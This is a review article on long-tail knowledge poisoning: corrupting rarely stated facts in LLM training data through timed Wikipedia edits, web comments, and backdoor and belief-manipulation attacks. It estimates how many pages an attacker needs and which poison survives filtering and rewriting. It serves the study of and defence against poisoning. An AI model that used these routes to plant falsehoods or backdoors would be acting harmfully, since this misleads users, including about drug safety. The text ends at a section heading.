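# Long-Tail Knowledge Poisoning: Corrupting Rare Facts in the Training Data of Large Language Models

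## Rare facts, training data and poisoning

Long-tail knowledge poisoning means corrupting rarely stated facts in the training text of a large language model. These models answer questions largely from what they learned in training, and most of their training text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Although some facts appear there in tens of thousands of documents, most appear in only a handful, and for those a few false documents may be enough to change the model's answer.

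Developers train a model in stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, one token at a time (a token is the unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word). The result is a base model, which can continue any text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning is shorter training of an existing model on a small, chosen dataset. If that dataset consists of example requests and replies, the process is called instruction tuning, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Developers can also resume pre-training on new text, such as a collection of medical papers, which is called continued pre-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) noted in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that earlier research on poisoning large models had kept to the cheaper later stages because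 pre-training costs so much.

Modern training corpora are too large for anyone to read in full. The open OLMo models, whose makers publish all their training data, learned from 7.4 trillion tokens, or about 27 terabytes, according to *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026). *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the latest OLMo models, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages, and 0.067% come from Wikipedia.

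### How a fact gets into the weights

A model contains no list of facts. Its knowledge lies in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and researchers have a partial account of how. Current language models are mostly transformers: stacks of layers that carry a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and modify it as it passes through. One part of each layer, the feed-forward part, works rather like a memory with keys and values. In the account given in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and leaving out constant terms, it turns an incoming vector x into

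output = Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each kᵢ is a learned key, each vᵢ is its value, and φ is a simple function that converts the strength of a match into a weight for that value. For example, if the text so far is a question about what happens when a patient takes two particular drugs together, x matches certain keys, and their values make the model more likely to predict "bleeding". The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) presents this interpretation alongside the hypothesis that attention, the component that moves information between tokens, matters more for storing knowledge. Poisoning can work under either view because training changes both attention and these keys and values.

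Training writes to this memory by small corrections. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, give a simplified version for one layer with weight matrix W. When a training example pairs a key k with a value v, the weights change by

ΔW = γ (v − Wk) kᵀ

where γ is the step size and the bracket is the gap between the value in the example and the value the layer currently returns. Documents that agree with one another push the weights the same way until the gap closes. A false document enters the formula exactly as a true one does, and no term in it stands for truth.

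Models trained this way learn rare facts poorly. In the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out that a fact's expected share of the weight updates is proportional to its frequency in the corpus. A rare fact therefore gets few and irregular corrections, which updates from more common material can overwrite. Models also have limited capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights; if the figure holds for the OLMo model with 7 billion, that model could memorise roughly 3 gigabytes of its 27 terabytes of training data. Repetition strongly affects what a model retains. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) found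 that accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents relevant to it.

### The long tail

The number of documents per fact is very uneven, and Badhe and colleagues describe it as roughly a power law. In the textbook form of a power law, the hundredth most frequent item appears about a hundredth as often as the first, and the curve then trails off into a long tail, made up of an enormous number of items that appear only once or twice.

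The biomedical literature covers some subjects far more than others. Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) report in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* that more than 106,000 papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature, mention type 1 diabetes, while about 23 mention Evans syndrome, a rare disease. They also took 59,705 medical facts from a clinical knowledge base and counted the PubMed documents that mention both halves of each fact, such as a disease and its treatment. The count was below ten for 52,297 of the facts, or 88%, and reached a thousand for only 386.

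A fact's supporting documents are the documents that state its true version. Suppose, as an invented example, that two pairs of drugs each cause dangerous internal bleeding when taken together. Doctors prescribe the first pair together very often, and its interaction has 20,000 supporting documents in a training corpus. They seldom prescribe the second pair together, and its interaction has 20 supporting documents: some case reports, a regulator's notice and a few pages copied from it.

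Long-tail knowledge means facts that few documents in the training corpus state. The cut-off is a convention. Yi and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and call it long-tail if |D(s, o)| < α, where D(s, o) is the set of documents that mention both subject and object. They set α at 10. Kandpal and colleagues, in one of their analyses, treated questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents as rare. The invented drug interaction is long-tail by Kandpal's cut-off but has slightly too many documents to meet Yi's.

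Badhe and colleagues found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge in the literature, and they regard low frequency as necessary but insufficient. They sort the tail by kind of sparsity: linguistic (languages and dialects with little text), cultural, domain-specific, and temporal, which covers both events too recent for the corpus and history that few people now write about. They also object that a bare count ignores importance, since a fact that is rare on the general web may be basic knowledge in materials science or contract law. The objection is fair, since in the drug example a patient who takes the second pair bleeds just as badly. But experimenters can vary how often a fact appears, and its importance is harder to quantify.

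### Three measures of rarity

Researchers measure rarity in at least three ways and often write as if the choice made no difference. The most direct way is to count documents in the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues used software to tag every person, place and thing mentioned in several corpora, then counted the documents containing both the main entity of a question and the main entity of its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts agreed well across corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would mean an identical ordering, 0 no relation). However, they overstate the number of documents that support the answer. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. At that rate,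 only about seven of every 20 counted documents would state the fact.

Wikipedia page views are much easier to collect. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and graded each by the monthly views of its subject's Wikipedia page. They used page views to estimate how often people discuss the subject on the web, because corpus counts take massive computation and some developers keep their corpora private. The third measure is search volume. Peng and colleagues divided topics into "dominant" and "long-tail" by Google searches and page views, and paired each dominant topic with an obscure one from the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor.

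These measures tend to agree for famous subjects but much less for obscure ones. Mozafari and colleagues took five types of entity, such as people and places, and for each type selected the 200 that appear least often in the OLMo corpus and the 200 that appear most often. Page views and corpus frequency had an average rank correlation of 0.76 over all 2,000 entities. Among the rarest it was 0.10, and for the rarest people and places it was practically zero. Part of this difference comes from the design, because a sample made of two extremes will correlate well on any measure that separates famous entities from obscure ones, and a narrower band will correlate less. But the correlation among the most frequent entities alone was still 0.41, so page views do seem to track corpus frequency less well for rare entities.

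Results from other comparisons vary widely. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between popularity and frequency in The Pile, an older training corpus, for 525 concepts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found a correlation of only 0.35 between page views and frequency in a sample of Wikipedia text, over 35,868 entities. Some studies use counts of entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, instead of page views, but these also correlate weakly with frequency. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.29 for an earlier version of the Dolma corpus.

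One reason for the disagreement is that page views and searches usually measure interest in an entity, but rarity is a property of a fact. Both drugs in the rare pair could have millions of page views, and their interaction would still have 20 supporting documents. Kandpal and colleagues found that for questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either entity alone no longer tracked whether models answered correctly. The other reason is that views and searches record what people look up, while a corpus contains what people wrote. An obscure place may make the news and draw many page views after the corpus is closed. To avoid this, Mozafari and colleagues counted page views only through the end of 2024, giving Greenland as their example.

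Document count is the measure most closely related to how poisoning works, because false documents have to compete with the ones that support the fact. Views and searches better indicate how many people would see the false answer. Peng and colleagues report that long-tail topics are easier to corrupt, but their long-tail topics are ones that few people look up. Those topics probably have fewer documents too, though that is an inference.

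### Backdoors and belief manipulation

A poisoned document is one that someone has placed so that a model trained on it will learn something false or harmful. The poison count is the number of such documents, or of the tokens in them, and the poison rate is their share of all training data. If a corpus of a trillion tokens contains 50 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each, the poison count is 50 documents and the poison rate is 0.000005%.

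Much of the best-known research concerns backdoors, which are behaviours planted in training that appear only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger string. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, is the source of the often-quoted figure of 250 documents. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because testers do not know the trigger.

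Belief manipulation changes a model's stated facts or preferences for every user who asks, without a trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested it with 50 product comparisons, such as HP printers against Epson, and 50 factual ones, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. They counted a success when the model gave the false or favoured statement a higher probability than its opposite. Corrupting the rare drug interaction would be belief manipulation. The injected answer (the false answer in the poisoned documents) might be that the two drugs are safe together. Anyone could discover this by asking, but few people have a reason to ask about that pair until a patient needs both drugs.

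A direct probe tests the model on the altered fact itself. To separate the effect of the falsehood from that of the extra training, researchers also need a matched control, which is a model trained in the same way on true statements instead of false ones. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show why this control matters. After continued pre-training on false capital cities, one model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.39 percentage points. But it was only 0.31 points below the matched control's score, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all the loss therefore came from the additional training, which lowered the score even when the capitals were true.

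### False search results and edited weights

People often confuse poisoned training data with false pages that an assistant finds by live search. In November 2020, as Tian and Rizoiu recount, Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites. The fault was in the choice of sources. When a current model searches the web, it likewise reads the page when the question is asked, and its weights do not change. If the site's owner deletes the page or the search engine drops it, later answers can change at once. However, a page used in training affects the model's weights, and deleting the page afterwards does not change models already trained. The same false page can cause harm through both search and training.

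Editing a model's weights directly is different from poisoning its training data. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT, which Yi and colleagues tested on medical facts, find the layers that appear to hold a fact and calculate a change that makes the model return a new answer. Researchers developed them largely to correct outdated or mistaken knowledge without retraining. These methods require access to the weights, which makes poisoned documents unnecessary.

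### The attacker's position

The attacker who matters for long-tail poisoning has much more limited access. Graf and colleagues describe an ordinary web user who can publish text and test it on the filtering tools that some developers release. This person does not know which pages a crawler will collect and cannot access the training code, machines, training data or weights, so their influence over the model is indirect and probabilistic. Zhang, Rando and colleagues add that the attacker does not know the model's architecture and does not control the order of the training documents or the later training that makes the model an assistant.

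Within those limits, experimenters let the attacker poison very different amounts of data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues mostly allowed 0.1% of the training data, or a billion tokens in every trillion. Souly and colleagues allowed a fixed number of documents regardless of the size of the corpus, which is closer to what one person with a few websites could manage.

The attacker also wants the model to give one false answer and otherwise behave normally, because a general decline in quality would draw the developer's attention. Peng and colleagues imitated such an attack by changing a single detail, such as a date, place or name, in otherwise accurate text. After they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 250 such samples about well-known topics, its MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.1.

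### No, few or many supporting documents

How hard the attacker's task is should depend on what the corpus already holds about the fact, and three cases need separating.

A fact may have no supporting documents because it concerns a new drug, an event after the crawl, or something the attacker made up. Such subjects are often data voids, where so little reliable text exists that whoever writes about them dominates the available material. An unpoisoned model has learned nothing about them and will often produce a fluent guess, as Badhe and colleagues note of rare topics generally. No other documents contradict the poisoned ones. Backdoor triggers are similar, since a made-up string has no earlier meaning for the model to unlearn.

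The rare drug interaction appears correctly in only 20 documents. The model may have learned the truth weakly from them, and the false version has to displace it. Fifty poisoned documents would outnumber the true ones by five to two. For the common interaction, the true documents would outnumber the same 50 by 400 to one, although the poison rate in the whole corpus would be identical. These numbers are invented, and experiments would have to test whether a model simply follows the majority.

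Published results do not always separate these cases. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with a count of zero as probable tagging errors, whereas the under-ten group of Yi and colleagues includes zeros by definition. Poisoning experiments often use facts with very many supporting documents. Tian and Rizoiu taught models that the capital of France is Berlin, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues taught models that California is larger than Texas. Famous facts are convenient because models reliably know them beforehand, so any change is easy to see. For a fact with 20 supporting documents, an experimenter must first check whether the model learned it at all.

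## How false documents reach a training corpus

A false page can change a model's weights only if a copy of it ends up in the training corpus. The attacker controls the text on the page but not the steps that follow. For a corpus of web text, a crawler visits the page and saves its code. Software then extracts the readable text, and filters remove documents that look like spam, are in the wrong language or score badly for quality. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the remaining text.

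For a long time, researchers paid little attention to these steps. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers assumed an attacker could alter the training data. They asked whether this was possible in practice, and found two ways to do it for the datasets of the time.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content. Large image collections often took this form, partly for copyright reasons. The publisher supplied an address and a caption for each image, and users downloaded the images themselves. But domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed domain controls what its addresses return. An attacker can therefore show later users different images from the ones the dataset's compiler saw, which Carlini and colleagues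 call split-view poisoning.

In 2022, researchers looked up the domains hosting the images in ten datasets and checked which were for sale. For less than $60 a year, someone could have bought enough of these domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in any one of the datasets. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. When the researchers replaced only 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, a test model misclassified the picture they had targeted 60% of the time.

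The researchers also bought a few of the domains and logged the requests that arrived, returning only error messages. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none. The most suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who answered every request for an image with an advertisement. Six of the datasets have since added digital fingerprints that let users detect a changed image.

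The $60 estimate applies to images, not to most text. Common Crawl distributes the pages it has saved, so every user gets the same copy, and buying a domain later does not change the copies already saved.

The other attack works on text. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead offers periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which many training corpora include. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot copies an article before they do, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict roughly when the snapshot would copy each article. They made no edits themselves, but used 18 months of editing records to estimate that well-timed changes could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. They repeated the analysis for 35 other languages, and 22 were easier to poison than English.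 The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

The researchers do not expect anyone to reach such rates, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. Those obstacles matter much less to someone who wants to falsify a single obscure article. The estimate also depends on how quickly editors revert bad changes. The researchers could measure this only for changes that someone reverted, so their data omit falsehoods that nobody noticed. About a third of the reversions they measured took more than an hour.

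### Ten years of invented history

A falsehood about an obscure subject can go unnoticed for years. Between 2012 and 2022, a Chinese Wikipedia editor using the pseudonym Zhemao wrote more than 200 interconnected articles containing invented medieval Russian history. She read Russian sources through machine translation and made up elaborate details wherever the translation left gaps. One article described a silver mine at Kashin. She attached her inventions to real places and states, and wrote many of the articles to support earlier fabrications, so a reader who checked one against another could have found that they agreed. She also posed as a scholar of Russian history and used other accounts.

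The hoaxes began years before large language models existed, so they were not an attempt at poisoning, but they show that the careful timing in the snapshot attack is sometimes unnecessary. Any snapshot of the Chinese Wikipedia from that decade would have contained whichever hoax articles existed when it was taken. Carlini and colleagues point out that multilingual corpora tend to rely on Wikipedia more than English ones do, and that the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, was trained only on Wikipedia. Finding out whether that model or any other absorbed the invented history would take a direct probe.

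### Comments on other people's pages

Most of a modern corpus comes from ordinary websites, which an outsider cannot edit as one can Wikipedia, though many allow visitors to comment. In July 2026 Graf and colleagues published an estimate of how often the text of such a comment would reach the final corpus. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

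The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the chance that an outsider can place text on a page, the second is the chance that the text is still there after crawling and extraction, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the filters.

For the first factor they scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took saved copies of pages with comments, replaced the comments with their own short questions and answers, and ran the same extraction software that the makers of Dolma 3 used. Of the planted comments, 71.9% came through. The third factor has three parts. Rules about such things as length and repetition let 28.8% of the pages pass, a check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplied together, these give 5.5%. The whole chain is then

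0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%, about one page in 750.

The planted text seems to have caused little of the loss at the filters. The filters assess each page as a whole, and pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. The filters do not test whether statements are true, and one simulated comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia easily passed the quality classifier.

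To get n documents into the corpus, an attacker has to try about n/P(include) pages, where P(include) is the probability that a given page is included. For the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, that is about 186,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million to allow for lower inclusion rates, and they think automated commenting could reach it. The 50 poisoned documents in the invented drug example would take about 37,000 pages. The 250 comes from experiments with triggers, so neither number establishes how many documents it takes to change a model's belief about a rare fact.

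The figure of 186,000 counts pages drawn at random from the crawl. The attacker would post on only about 6,300 of them, the 3.4% that have comments. However, of the 372,883 pages with comment systems in the paper's breakdown, only 23% let visitors post without creating an account. If the attacker could post only on pages like these, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03%, and the number of random pages needed for 250 documents would rise to more than 800,000.

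Graf and colleagues correctly point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but that figure is for an attacker who tries to comment on every page in the crawl.

The 0.13% estimate is uncertain for other reasons too, and its first two factors are probably too high. To avoid harming real websites and their users, the researchers tested posting only on WordPress sites running on their own machines with default settings. Real sites may block automated posts in ways that a saved page does not show, and moderators may delete a comment before any crawler arrives. The sample also came from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so the estimate does not account for the chance that the crawler won't return after the comment appears. The filtering rate comes from a single open pipeline that keeps only English text. Commercial developers do not publish their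 filtering rates, which could be higher or lower.

### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that text in online advertisements does not reach the corpus, even though anyone can pay to display it on thousands of sites. A crawler like Common Crawl's saves the code that the server sends but does not run the scripts in it. Advertisements load later, when a visitor's browser runs those scripts. Among more than a million advertising slots in the saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

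Some crawlers run the scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a full browser. Most advertising slots now filled, but about three quarters of them held a separate embedded document, which browsers keep apart from the page for security reasons, so the advertisement appeared on the screen but not in the page's own text. Another 5.6% of slots placed text directly in the page, but this text consisted of stray pieces of code and topic links that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show. The study covered advertisements that networks place automatically. It left out sponsored articles, which a site's owner chooses or approves, because they would be hard to buy on the necessary scale.

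### What automatic rewriting removes

The 0.13% figure applies if text enters the corpus exactly as the extraction software produced it. Some developers now have a language model rephrase noisy web pages into cleaner prose first. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison by planting four types of it, each in 257 to 310 pages that had already passed every filter. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

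Claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages. Random characters, which teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2%. A third type of poison placed a trigger string before an unsafe answer. The content of the answer usually survived (70%), but the trigger survived in only 6.7% of pages, and the backdoor doesn't work without it. The fourth type, which relied on repeating a question word for word, almost disappeared.

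Rewriting documents protects much better against backdoors than against belief manipulation, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep a text's meaning and change its wording. A false claim is part of the meaning, so a competent rewriter keeps it. Rewriters tend to remove gibberish, which has no meaning to keep, and arbitrary triggers, which look like typing errors. If a developer rewrote everything, the inclusion rate for false claims would fall only from 0.13% to about 0.09%.

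These were opinions about famous brands, such as Boeing versus Airbus. A rewriting model might correct a false statement about a well-known fact but would be less likely to detect an error about a rare one. If so, errors about rare facts would survive rewriting more often, but the experiment did not compare the two.

### How far known material has travelled

HalfLife describes a simulated attack. In real cases, people have published false or slanted text that AI systems may have taken in, but the evidence traces the text further along the path from the web to a model's weights in some cases than in others.

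Activists who want to damage AI models started at least two projects in January 2026. One, Poison Fountain, asks website owners to feed corrupted material to crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its stated wish to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A participant told the technology site *The Register* that members work for major US AI companies and that the material is buggy code. The code is therefore meant to make models worse in general rather than to plant a particular false fact. Landymore could not tell how many sites would take part or whether AI companies would filter the material out.

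The other project is a Reddit forum, r/poisonai, whose members post absurd falsehoods in the hope that models will absorb them. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), which calls the forum r/poison, it had 46,000 followers by August. Its best-known success came in June, when the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews describes the model as having absorbed the claim, and Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, writes that the forum seems to have succeeded in its aim. But the posts gave June 7 as the date of death and Dellinger's article appeared on June 25, which leaves very little time to crawl the posts, train a model on them and release it. The false answer was also part of an AI summary of search results, so the model almost certainly took the claim from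 posts retrieved during the search, and the case is not evidence that the posts entered training data.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that poisoning a commercial model is considerably harder than posting falsehoods, because companies filter and review their data first. The HalfLife figures partly support this, since the filters rejected about 19 in 20 of the pages that reached them. But those filters selected for language and quality, so a false statement in good English could still pass.

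Articles from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in enormous volume, have reached Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. This is a tiny share of an archive that adds about two billion items with each monthly release, but on a topic that few other sites cover, a few dozen of those pages might be most of what a crawler finds.

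DFRLab's evidence on Pravda shows that the pages are in the crawl, which is weaker than its conclusion that training data is already compromised. A developer may still filter the pages out, and DFRLab could not check whether any model had learned from them. The model it used for testing, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed. Chatbots sometimes repeat Pravda claims, but they can find those through live search.

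Other state media have clearly reached a filtered corpus. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* compares official Chinese media with the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. The comparison used overlap in five-word sequences and matched 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the share that came from the Chinese Wikipedia. Because the method compares wording, it can also detect copies on other sites. This need not have been deliberate poisoning. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, notes in an account by Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that state efforts to shape public discussion can influence language models unintentionally. Commercial developers do not disclose their corpora, so outsiders cannot make the same count for them.

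Researchers without access to a corpus can test whether a model reproduces documents that may have been in it. DFRLab gave the Llama model the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Llama continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times in 2023. A long passage is very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the training data almost certainly included a copy of the article, though that copy may not have come from Common Crawl.

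The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. It also failed for Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media, because the crawler had saved empty pages. The sites load their articles with scripts, which also keep advertisements out of the crawl. Press releases on the same network do not depend on scripts, and the model could reproduce one almost exactly.

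DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as a sign that a page in Common Crawl does not always end up in a model's training data. That is true in general, since developers discard most of what they crawl, but the failed test is weak evidence for it. Models tend to recite text that appears many times in their training data. A page that appeared only once or twice could still have shifted a model's answers a little, even if the model cannot reproduce a sentence of it.

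## How a model learns a fact from a few documents

Training treats true and false documents alike, so studies of how models learn facts also apply to poisoned ones. Researchers have mostly used true facts and harmless fabrications, such as biographies of invented people. Most of these studies use pre-training, so they are more relevant to poisoned web text than fine-tuning experiments are, but their models are usually much smaller than commercial ones.

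### More documents, higher accuracy

Kandpal and colleagues put quiz questions to BLOOM, a family of open models with up to 176 billion weights, and grouped the questions by the number of relevant documents in BLOOM's training data. The largest model answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of relevant documents, by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase.

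Other researchers got a similar curve when they controlled exactly how many times each fact appeared. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment in which they inserted 2,048 invented facts into pre-training data at different rates. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was close to chance for facts the models had never seen and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of insertions.

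To test whether the documents caused the learning, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web corpus. They then took 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document, about 30% of the corpus, and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on rare questions, because the original model had already answered most of them wrongly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that documents cause a model to learn common facts, but only weak evidence that they do so for rare facts.

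In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made much smaller deletions. They found facts that an OLMo 2 model had just learned, returned to the previous saved copy of the model, and repeated that stretch of training without the documents that named both a fact's subject and its object. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always choosing the most common answer. The model failed to learn the facts at all only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, which was 17% to 44% of the data.

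Documents that do not state a fact may therefore help a model learn it. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that some of the remaining accuracy could also have come from documents in earlier training. In the invented drug example, pages that describe each drug separately as a blood thinner might help a model predict bleeding when a patient takes both, but a count of supporting documents would not include those pages.

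### A jump, then forgetting

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learned individual facts. They took partly trained copies of an OLMo model with 7 billion weights and resumed pre-training on its original data, adding 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars led by a politician called Zorgon.

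The researchers trained the model once on 40 of the passages, ten times on another 40 in identical wording, and ten times on the last 40 with new wording each time. The repetitions were 100 steps apart, and each step was one update of the weights, computed from about 4 million tokens of text. Training then continued on ordinary text for 1,500 steps. Throughout, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences. Some of these came straight from the passages, some were rewordings, and some required combining several statements.

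Each exposure raised the probability almost immediately. The probability peaked within about 50 steps, then fell as the model trained on other text. If the passage appeared again before the gain had disappeared, the next jump started from a higher level. The jumps were largest for copied sentences and smallest for those that combined statements. They were also larger in the model with 7 billion weights than in the one with 1 billion. But a copy already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than one trained on 170 billion.

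To describe the forgetting, Chang and colleagues defined R(t) as the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak, measured in log probability. It is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model is back where it started. They found that R falls in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of time, which gives

R(t) ≈ a log₁₀(τ / t)

where a is the share lost with each tenfold increase in time, and τ is the time at which nothing remains. For the copy that had read 500 billion tokens, with reworded passages and reworded test sentences, a was 0.23 and τ was about 87 billion tokens, or 21,000 steps. After 100 steps the model would keep 0.23 × log₁₀(210), or 53% of its gain. After 1,000 steps it would keep 30%, and after 10,000 steps 7%.

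Chang and colleagues call τ the learnability threshold. If a fact returns only at longer intervals than this, every exposure starts from nothing and the fact never accumulates, however long training lasts. They estimated the threshold at three points in training. With reworded passages and test sentences, the results were:

| Tokens read before the test | Gain lost per tenfold increase in time | Interval at which all gain is lost |
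|---|---|---|
| 170 billion | 20 points | 275 billion tokens |
| 500 billion | 23 points | 87 billion tokens |
| 1.5 trillion | 21 points | 295 billion tokens |

These thresholds are rough. The researchers measured forgetting for 1,500 steps, about 6 billion tokens, and extrapolated the line at least tenfold beyond that. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimated threshold. The researchers also warn that the true threshold probably varies between facts, for instance with the number of related facts in the data.

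The 87-billion-token threshold also depends on batch size, the amount of text used for each update. With batches a sixteenth of the size, it fell to about 2.5 billion tokens. Experiments with small batches may therefore make forgetting look faster than it is in full-scale pre-training.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about spacing from complete training runs. The researchers inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into web text, with between one and 256 copies of each, and trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus showed weaker memorization on nearly all tests. Forgetting between exposures would produce this result, since the copies were on average five times as far apart in the larger corpus. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of documents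 needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as the corpus grew.

The position of the copies in training also mattered. When Wei and colleagues put all the copies in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised the material. Putting them all in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout.

### Exact copies and paraphrases

In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, identical passages produced larger jumps than reworded ones, but the model forgot them somewhat faster, and by the end the two groups had gained about the same. On reworded test sentences, the model lost 25 points per tenfold increase in time for exact copies and 23 for paraphrases at 500 billion tokens, and 21 for both at 1.5 trillion.

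Varied wording more clearly affects what the model can do with the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated statement with training on varied examples. Models trained on the repeated statement could recall the fact and answer reworded questions, but they did worse when they had to apply it, combine it with another fact or reason about a counterfactual. Repeating the statement for 192 training steps did not consistently improve their answers to those harder questions.

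Wei and colleagues found something similar with invented biographies. After training on 16 exact copies of a biography, a model with 8 billion weights almost always chose the correct missing detail when the prompt supplied the rest of the text. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name, which is closer to an ordinary question. When there were many copies, a model trained on paraphrases did better on name-only prompts than one trained on exact copies. But a model trained on reworded questions from the MMLU test still could not answer the originals.

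Exact copies have another disadvantage, which is that developers routinely remove duplicates from their corpora. Fifty identical pages might therefore count as one.

Repetition does not always help, either. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) describes models trained on each of a set of facts between ten and 10,000 times. Beyond a certain frequency, they retained less, and eventually did worse than models that had not been trained on the facts at all. Larger models reached this point after fewer repetitions. But the researchers raised the frequency of a whole body of knowledge at once, so the result may not apply to repeating a single fact.

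### Model size and sudden transitions

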